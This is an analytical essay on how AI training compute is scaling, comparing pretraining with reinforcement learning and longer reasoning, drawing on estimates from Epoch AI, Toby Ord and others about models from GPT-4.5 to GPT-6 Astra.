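GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so the larger run did help. But o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Kaplan found something similar at Anthropic, where the index rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the loss barely changed. He was arguing against Pachocki's proposal that developers agree to limits based partly on pretraining loss, so he had reason to pick striking cases.

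The table can't show what GPT-4.5 would have scored with o3's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the spare compute to find out. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

It is hard to tell whether larger pretraining runs were a poor bargain in themselves or only compared with a cheaper alternative, because $200 million looks like a bad price mainly when $4 million buys as much. If the alternative was the main reason, the move away from larger runs should have been temporary. Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for this later training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million expense becomes $200 million in eight months, and the later training is no longer cheaper. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly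 OpenAI's chief research officer, also wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

Part of the stall may have been specific to OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the company had had pretraining problems but had now fixed them. They said that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had meanwhile gained significantly from scaling up pretraining.

### What is known about the newer models

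In thezvi's reading of the graph of OpenAI's published losses, they changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. By the end of 2026 they were below 0.8. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as confirmation that pretraining never hit a ceiling, but would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. That would help a great deal, because OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and nobody outside the company can separate the two.

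Pretraining improved somewhat even during the flat stretch. tmychow cites estimates that GPT-4o was several times smaller than GPT-4 but had slightly lower loss. OpenAI seems to have used better pretraining to make its models cheaper instead of more capable. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly a measurement artifact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that it was trained on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* also reports 100,000 GPUs, of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, the run would have used 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, three to four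 times what tmychow's estimates imply for GPT-4.5. That would support Epoch AI's prediction, but this is a rough calculation from press reports, and an unknown part of the run may have been RL. Before the release, IT之家's *预估为GPT-6模型* (2026) reported a rumour that Astra might have 10 trillion parameters.

Like GPT-4, Astra is a poor test of compute alone. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model "lightly looped", which suggests that it runs text through some of its layers more than once, so its design changed along with its scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

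Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 80 billion of them at a time, and was pretrained on 16,000 Blackwell GPUs for 38 days. On the same assumptions about the chips, that is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. Yet Microsoft reports a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, well below GPT-4.5's 0.876. If these figures are right, pretraining methods improved a lot between the two models, and a developer no longer needs a run as large as GPT-4.5's to beat its loss.

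Anthropic's disclosures suggest the same. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, is estimated to have used more than that. Early in 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

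Claude Mythos Preview may be an exception. Anthropic withheld it from general release because of its "large increase in capabilities". *AI 162 visions of mythos*, which covers documents that Anthropic accidentally exposed, quotes a commentator who described the model as a new tier, larger and more expensive than the company's Opus models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that training it took about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total compute. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes this guess and reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

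Gemini 3 may be the best counterexample to the stall. Kourabi and Patel, who are outside analysts, estimate that Google spent less than 5% as much compute on later training as on pretraining for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They think the share rose for Gemini 3 but stayed small compared with that of other laboratories. If they are right, RL can explain less of Google's progress than of OpenAI's.

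There appears to be no reliable public estimate of total training compute for Gemini 3, Mythos Preview or Astra.

### The delay between chips and models

A pause in visible scaling is hard to interpret because large clusters take years to build. According to Lockwood, Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site of its Fairwater supercomputer in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, and expected to finish building in 2026. New chips also take time to install. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra systems for 2027, but Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects customers to install only a fraction of them by the end of 2028 and most in 2029.

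Once a supercomputer is running, the developer still has to run experiments, pretrain the model for some months, train it further and test it. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had built the supercomputer for GPT-4's successor, and GPT-4.5 came out nine months later. The models of 2025 therefore reflect hardware decisions that companies made two or three years earlier.

OpenAI could hardly have done a much larger training run at the time. You estimates that the company had about 500,000 GPUs in early 2025, and he told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundredfold step up from GPT-4 by the usual rule of thumb, would have needed at least 200,000. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments, and experiments took most of its compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Tying up around half the chips for three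 months "would be pretty irresponsible", You said. GPT-4.5's training run was already too large for any single cluster available to OpenAI, so engineers had to link several.

Releasing a model with a hundred times the compute every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would still require almost fivefold growth each year. We should therefore expect a gap of two or three years between big steps even if the scaling law held perfectly and every developer wanted a larger model.

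The delay also makes the giant clusters of 2026 weaker evidence that developers still believe in pretraining. Companies planned many of these clusters when GPT-4 was new, and Lockwood thinks they kept building mostly because they had already spent so much. Plans made after GPT-4.5's poor reception would be better evidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI to train its next model on 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as Astra reportedly used, but Nvidia sells the chips and Huang gave no date.

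## Why can a new paradigm be scaled quickly at first?

Epoch AI thought that RL compute could grow tenfold every four months, far faster than any company can add chips. A developer can keep that up for a while because a new method starts out using a small part of the developer's total compute. Once the method takes up a large part, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Scaling a method this quickly is useful only if it keeps improving with more compute, and some promising methods have not.

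### How a small share grows

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL. Increasing RL compute a hundredfold, to 100 units, only about doubles the total, from 101 to 200. Increasing it another hundredfold, to 10,000 units, raises the total about 50-fold, from 200 to 10,100.

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI of how far reasoning training could scale, Josh You estimated that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. The last column of the table shows how long each tenfold increase in RL compute takes at that rate if pretraining compute stays fixed.

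| RL compute | Total compute | RL's share | Growth in total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% | | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 1.1× | under a month |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 1.8× | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 5.5× | 15 months |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% | 9.2× | 19 months |

The first hundredfold increase in RL compute takes about six months, and the next takes nearly three years. If each tenfold increase improves the model by a similar amount, the first two together cost less than the developer has already spent on pretraining, but the third costs nine times as much as pretraining did.

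In practice developers usually want to enlarge pretraining too. The general rule is

growth in RL compute = growth in total compute × growth in RL's share

If a developer's total compute grows fourfold in a year while RL's share rises from 1% to 50%, RL compute grows 200-fold, and pretraining compute still doubles. The following year, RL's share can at most double, so RL compute can grow at most eightfold, and only if the developer gives up pretraining. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute, which is fourfold a year.

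RL's share of training compute will probably stop rising well before 100%, because RL needs a good pretrained model to start from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took models from various points in pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed budget on RL. With small budgets, it worked best to spend most of the compute on pretraining, and the best share for RL rose as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, also finds that RL's best share rises at first, but it then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. If RL's share went from 1% to a third and stopped there, the one-off boost would be 33-fold.

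### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, and presented a graph on which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. You thinks the graph almost certainly showed only RL compute. An early version of o1 on the same graph had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. If that had been all its training compute, it would probably have been hopeless at AIME.

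OpenAI did not publish absolute figures, but the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed enough for a rough calculation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Only 5,000 of these came after pretraining and the extension to longer texts, which works out to $10,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek then used RL to turn the V3 base model into a reasoning model, R1, which scored about as well as o1. Epoch AI estimates that this RL took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million. Spending on later training thus rose about a hundredfold, while the total training cost rose by less than a fifth. The hundredfold figure may be somewhat too high, because V3's later training copied reasoning skills from an earlier model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours probably don't include the cost of training that model.

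Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained R1 in much the same way in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that developers usually make progress by spending more on the same kind of training, or by finding improvements that make it cheaper. If an improvement doubles efficiency, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million, and companies generally spend the saving on a better model. Occasionally, though, the kind of training they scale changes. From 2020 to 2023 it was pretraining, and in 2024 RL on chains of thought became a new focus.

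Because this kind of RL was new, Amodei argued, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and companies were already working towards spending hundreds of millions and billions. He called this a "crossover point", when several companies with strong pretrained models could each produce a good reasoning model, and he expected it to end quickly as everyone spent more. He was also arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China, so it suited him to describe DeepSeek's success as temporary. Josh You also points out that it's unclear whether Amodei's dollar figures refer to real models, and that he was presumably guessing about other companies. But the $1 million figure does match the estimate for R1.

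Josh You concluded that the fast phase could last perhaps a year, after which growth in RL compute would slow to the general rate and progress in reasoning models might slow too. The largest training runs of early 2025 used more than 10^26 FLOP in total, at least 170 times as much as R1's RL. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, RL would catch up from R1's level in about eleven months. He also warned that developers could run out of suitable hard problems before they ran out of chips, and that the experiments needed to find good problems and rewards might cost far more than the final run.

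### RL's share in 2026

It is hard to check whether RL caught up on schedule. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described laboratories' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported spending more than 10% of the model's pretraining cost on post-training. It also said that the model had narrower world knowledge than leading closed models because it used less total training compute. More RL on mathematics and code would do little to broaden that knowledge.

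The clearest case from 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes coding tools. In February, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced that the company had scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining. If pretraining and post-training used about equal amounts of compute, and nearly all the post-training was RL, total compute rose only 1.9-fold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published comparable figures for their 2026 models.

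Scaling up RL multiplies a company's own training bill by a larger factor when the company builds on someone else's model. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model pretrained by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor didn't pay for that pretraining, so nearly all of its own training bill was for later training, and a twentyfold increase in RL would multiply the bill by almost twenty. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This is a natural step for a developer whose RL has outgrown its base model, though a company might also want its own base model for other reasons.

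We can't infer unpublished figures for RL compute from a model's test scores. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1, yet by You's estimate its RL took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining the original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which also scored impressively, RL took less than 0.01%. Both companies had first trained their models on worked solutions written by other reasoning models, which takes much less compute than having a model find the solutions by trial and error.

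### Why a later paradigm can grow faster

OpenAI increased pretraining compute by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Over the five years from 2018 to 2023, that is about sixteenfold a year, while a tenfold increase every four months would be a thousandfold a year. Companies had to pay for and build ever larger clusters as pretraining grew. When RL on reasoning began to work, many of the chips it needed were already running.

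DeepSeek may already have had enough chips to run a hundred times as much RL as it used for R1. It pretrained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, but Amodei cites reports that the company had about 50,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, R1's RL would have taken about 500,000 GPU-hours, or ten days on V3's cluster. A hundred times as much would have taken six weeks on all 50,000 chips. This assumes that the reports were right, the different types of chip worked equally well and DeepSeek didn't need the chips for anything else.

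Developers usually need their chips for experiments and for answering customers' questions. Moving chips from experiments to a new method slows the experiments down. RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, because the model spends much of the time writing answers. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumed that developers get 15–35% of a chip's top speed in pretraining and only 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints, one FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time, so RL uses up a cluster's capacity sooner than its share of FLOP suggests.

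The later researchers find a method, the more chips are available to scale it. If total compute grows fourfold a year and the first successful experiment needs the same amount of compute whenever it happens, a method found two years later has sixteen times as much room to scale. If the compute used for the method grows tenfold every four months, that extra room adds only about five months to the fast phase. A later first experiment may also need more compute, since a method that works only on top of a strong model can't be tested until someone has trained one.

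### What the move to reasoning was worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the benefit of reasoning models as an amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different levels of pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They divided this by the amount GPT-4o had actually used to get a compute-equivalent gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the gain was about ninefold.

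Across several tests and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, the gain ranged from nothing to a hundredfold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, but they also need more compute when people use them. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Since the two factors multiply, each would be about threefold. Toby Ord attributes a larger share to longer thinking.

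Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to work with and had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The tests were also mostly in mathematics and science, where RL works best. About a tenth of a wider set of benchmarks showed no improvement. So "tenfold" is a reasonable summary for hard mathematics and science questions, but not for creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

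Did this change cause the faster progress since 2024? On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. But OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* claims only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. The exact month may not mean much, as a similar break in METR's time horizons falls in October 2024. A bigger problem is that models without reasoning training also began to improve faster. These are some of the record holders among them, from Epoch AI's data:

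| Model without reasoning training | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The record rose by 1.4 points in the first 13 months and by 10 points in the next 11 months. Some of the later models may have learned from the output of reasoning models, as V3 did, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before o1-preview.

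OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, 15 points above the best model of April. The best model without reasoning training had gained half as much, so by this crude division, reasoning accounts for the other half of the rise over those eight months. The true split could be quite different, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone runs from 124 to 137. This comparison can't be made after GPT-4.5, the last record holder without reasoning training.

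Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), gives stronger evidence that reasoning models sped up progress. It tested how well eight kinds of trend line predicted later results on four measures. On three of them, which lean heavily on mathematics and programming, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models worked best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it covers only about a year before reasoning models. Developers also began using more RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the trend lines can't separate their effects. Reasoning models probably explain much of the faster progress in mathematics and programming from late 2024 onwards,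 but they don't explain how that faster progress began.

If progress sped up because RL was cheap to scale, it should slow down once that is no longer true. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted this slowdown for 2026 or 2027. The gains from the fast phase would remain. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend, which is roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate.

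The slowdown had not appeared in Epoch AI's capabilities index by mid-2026. The top score rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025 and by another 7.4 in the following six months. This is evidence against the forecast but not against the arithmetic behind it, because developers had other ways to improve their models. For example, according to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems by January 2026 and could scale pretraining again. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also argues that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3, and more efficient RL has much the same effect as more compute.

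### Does every new paradigm bring room to scale?

When a method starts with a small budget, a developer can multiply that budget by a hundred just as cheaply whether the method is useless or good. So the claim that any new paradigm brings room to scale depends on whether new methods usually keep improving with more compute.

The familiar paradigms all had room to scale. Pretraining improved over a millionfold increase in compute. DeepMind made rapid progress in the board game Go by greatly increasing compute in the years before its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. RL on reasoning came next. But we remember these examples because they worked. Suppose researchers propose a hundred methods, five of them scale well, and people later call those five paradigms. Every known paradigm will then have scaled well, even though a new method had only a one in twenty chance of scaling well.

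Some promising methods disappointed. Monte Carlo tree search explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the ones that look best. AlphaGo relied on it, so it seemed a natural way to improve reasoning in language models, but until RL succeeded in 2024, attempts to use it this way had "only modest success", according to Epoch AI. Language may be harder to search than Go, because a Go player has at most 361 possible moves each turn, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands.

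Asking a model to think for longer also looked promising, because it needs no new training and a developer can use as many tokens as it can afford. But Epoch AI reports that with models such as the original GPT-4, the benefit shrank sharply as the chains of reasoning got longer, so using more compute this way gained little even though plenty was available.

It is hard to get enough attempts for RL on physical robots, and buying more GPUs would not make the robots move faster. If an attempt takes three minutes, a robot working without a break makes about 175,000 a year. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL involved generating about 2 trillion tokens, which would be 200 million attempts at 10,000 tokens each. A thousand robots would need more than a year to make that many.

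Not all of these failures have lasted. A method can fail for years because something else it needs is missing. Longer thinking became very useful once developers trained models for it with RL, so a survey made in 2023 would have misjudged it. Tree search may return as well. *DeepSearch* (2025) used it during RL training, instead of only when the model answers, and reported better results for the compute than from training longer. The experiments used small models, so it isn't yet clear whether the advantage holds at a larger scale.

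A fair test would therefore need a fixed starting date and deadline. Researchers could list every method that leading conferences or laboratories presented in, say, 2020 as a promising way to use more compute. For each method, they would record how much compute the first successful experiment used and whether anyone increased it a hundredfold within five years. A method would pass if the last tenfold increase still brought at least half as much improvement as the first. Methods that nobody tried to scale would be counted separately, since they neither passed nor failed. Laboratories would also have to disclose abandoned projects, which is probably the hardest part because a company gains little by telling competitors what to avoid.

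Nobody seems to have made such a count. The successes and failures here can't replace it, because they are only the cases that people wrote about. They do support a narrower claim than the one about any new paradigm: when a method has already improved steadily over one or two tenfold increases and still uses a small share of compute, a developer with plenty of chips can quickly find out how much further it improves.

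## What returns do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning give?

A developer with a good base model can use more compute to train it for longer with RL or to let it write more before it answers. OpenAI's published charts show test scores rising steadily with both. Toby Ord calculated from these charts in 2025 that increasing RL compute about 10,000-fold produces the same gain as increasing compute for longer reasoning 100-fold, though others dispute how much this ratio means. Experiments on smaller models suggest that RL's returns are predictable over a limited range and depend heavily on the training method, the base model and the supply of suitable problems.

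### Paying once or paying every time

A developer pays for RL once and every later answer benefits, whereas inference compute costs money for each answer. Letting a model write three times as much roughly triples the cost of every answer, and a company can't spread that cost over more customers, because each customer's answers require more inference compute.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord uses the step from o1 to o3 as an example. Using ten times as much RL compute might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of about 9%. If that improved the model as much as writing three times as many tokens per answer would have, OpenAI avoided a 200% increase in the cost of every answer.

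Scaling RL becomes less cost-effective as RL grows. Suppose pretraining and RL have each cost $100 million. Ten times the RL would cost another $900 million, while tripling the length of the answers would add twice the current cost of serving customers. If the two give the same improvement, as Ord estimates, more RL is still cheaper when the company expects to spend over $450 million serving customers during the model's lifetime. For the next tenfold increase, the threshold is $4.5 billion. So a company with very heavy use might sensibly keep scaling RL well after it stops being cheap, but a smaller one would have to stop.

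### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, one plotted against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but OpenAI later published a numbered version, which confirms that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase.

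Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord therefore puts the slope for RL at half the slope for inference, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

A simple check supports his arithmetic. Going from 20% to 80% improves the odds of a correct answer sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. Going from a third to two thirds improves them fourfold. Sixteenfold is fourfold twice over, so RL would need the hundredfold increase twice, or 10,000-fold in total. Extending the straight line on the graph instead gives about 4,300-fold, but that line can't be right for long because it eventually passes 100%.

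Ord also looked at a graph from the launch of o3 that covered four tenfold increases in RL compute across o1 and o3. The score rose from about 26% to 88%, a little better than his rule predicts. On another OpenAI graph, o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. Since o3 had ten times the RL compute, a tenfold increase in RL improved performance as much as a threefold increase in inference, which also fits his rule.

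Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is weaker evidence. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens to match it on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. He says this would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute. But he has no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so he is assuming the rule the comparison is supposed to confirm.

Ord then asks how much RL would match the hundredfold increase in pretraining from one GPT generation to the next. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, it would have to grow a millionfold. Ord calculates that such an increase, starting from Grok 4, would use five years of the world's electricity production. The steps in this estimate rely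 on different systems and tests, so the millionfold figure is much less certain than the 10,000-fold one.

### Better answers or longer answers?

RL makes a model better at reasoning and teaches it to use much longer chains of reasoning. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it, which gave the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

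| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers on MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg had attributed about half of the gain for the same pair of models to training. But they compared the older model with the new one's "no-thinking" mode, whose answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for that difference.

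The gain from longer reasoning needed both RL and the extra tokens, because the older model had not learned to use 30 times as many tokens. These percentages therefore don't mean that a developer could have had 82% of the gain without RL.

The same overlap may affect OpenAI's graph for RL. DeepSeek reported that its model's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during RL. If o1's answers also got longer during training, some of the improvement on the graph came from extra inference compute, and the return to RL at a fixed answer length would be even lower than Ord's estimate.

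### Why RL might have the shallower slope

Ord had argued in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. Late in pretraining, the model still learns about 3 bits from each token, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens and learn at most one bit, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would give it about 30,000 bits.

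A commenter on Ord's later essay, *How well does RL scale*, pointed out that RL's need for more compute can't by itself explain a shallower slope. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute, its curve would start further to the right, but on a logarithmic axis each further tenfold increase would add just as much performance as before. The curve flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues.

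Longer answers could reduce the return on training compute. In DeepSeek's run, answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If compute per step grows at the same rate, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is then half what it would be with answers of constant length.

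Ord accepted this as a possible part of the explanation, though he called the assumptions big. It accounts for RL needing twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, but he had estimated three times as many. The commenter guessed that the true figure was between one and a half and two, which would make a hundredfold increase in pretraining equivalent to a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL, rather than a millionfold increase. Holding answers to a fixed length might also help, although harder problems usually need longer answers.

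### Can inference compute replace RL?

Another commenter objected that Ord had compared RL compute and inference compute only in the range where both still improve performance. Extra inference compute eventually stops helping, and RL may raise the level at which that happens. The commenter asked whether xAI could match Grok 4 by giving a purely pretrained version of the model a hundred times more inference compute. If it couldn't, the 10,000-to-100 exchange rate applies only to problems that the weaker model can solve with enough tokens.

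Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that the developer still has to pay for that reasoning, so RL does not stop the cost per answer from rising. Epoch AI took a similar position in its February 2026 reply. It agreed that more inference compute is often the cheaper way to solve a problem that a model can solve at all, but said that RL also lets models do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before.

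Ord and the commenter also disagreed about how much customers would pay. Ord noted that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. If answers needed a thousand times more compute, the same use would cost $1,000 a day, and he thought most people's limit was near $10. The commenter expected customers to pay much more because the models would complete longer and more valuable tasks. That could well be true of companies that use AI for programming, an exception Ord allowed for. It seems less likely to be true of someone who wants a slightly better answer about a recipe.

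### How long does the extra cost last?

Epoch AI's main objection was that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to answer about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI put the overall decline at very roughly five to ten times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer would be reversed in two to three years.

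Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and more efficient software. Developers also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. They can also train a smaller model to imitate good solutions written by a large one, as Nvidia and Microsoft did for their reasoning models. The developer then pays for the large model's long reasoning once, much as it pays for RL, and users get the result more cheaply.

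Epoch AI cautions that benchmark prices may exaggerate the savings, because models trained by imitation seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks. It adds that models below a certain size may be unable to carry out long, varied tasks, however well they are trained.

The price of a given level of ability can fall while the price of the best models rises. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen rapidly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects that if present trends continue, access to the best models will become more expensive, while small models will soon catch up with today's best. High prices are therefore temporary for someone who needs a fixed level of ability and can wait, but a company that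 always wants the best model may keep paying them.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether a higher cost per task is a burden when the tasks are also larger. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $5 when a person would cost $100, and its successor completes an eight-hour task for $40 when a person would cost $800. The cost per task has grown eightfold, but AI still costs 5% as much as a person. Redwood Research would call it inference scaling only if AI's cost had risen relative to a person's, because progress that depends on raising this ratio must end when AI becomes more expensive than people.

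According to the essay, most progress in 2025 probably kept this share about the same, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they are not evidence for this claim. The distinction is still sound, and it weakens any argument that infers unsustainable costs from rising token counts alone.

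### What controlled experiments show

Company charts compare models that may differ in base model, training problems and test settings. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, changed these things one at a time. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured its success on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They described its progress with an S-curve:

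R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute and R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL, and C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the team's 16,000-hour tests, the best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. At that value, a model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so further RL on the same problems adds almost nothing.

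The study's largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, the study extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 hours. Both forecasts were good, but they extended compute only two- or threefold. DeepSeek used about 100,000 hours, on older chips, to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was under 4% of the model's pretraining compute. The study therefore doesn't reach the scale at which RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

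Some choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems per training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| Newer formulas for adjusting the model (CISPO, GSPO) | Higher ceiling |
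| Generating answers continuously while training | Similar ceiling, faster progress |
| Different ways of rescaling rewards | Little difference |

The division isn't entirely stable. When the team started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions, including those without the more precise arithmetic or the newer formula, ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. An improvement that makes a fragile method work may therefore add little to a robust one.

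Epoch AI cited these curves to argue against Ord's ratio. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used, so a better algorithm can change how much a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was still a tiny part of the budget. The experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they don't give a corrected ratio. But they show that Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 applies to particular models and methods, and later ones may do better.

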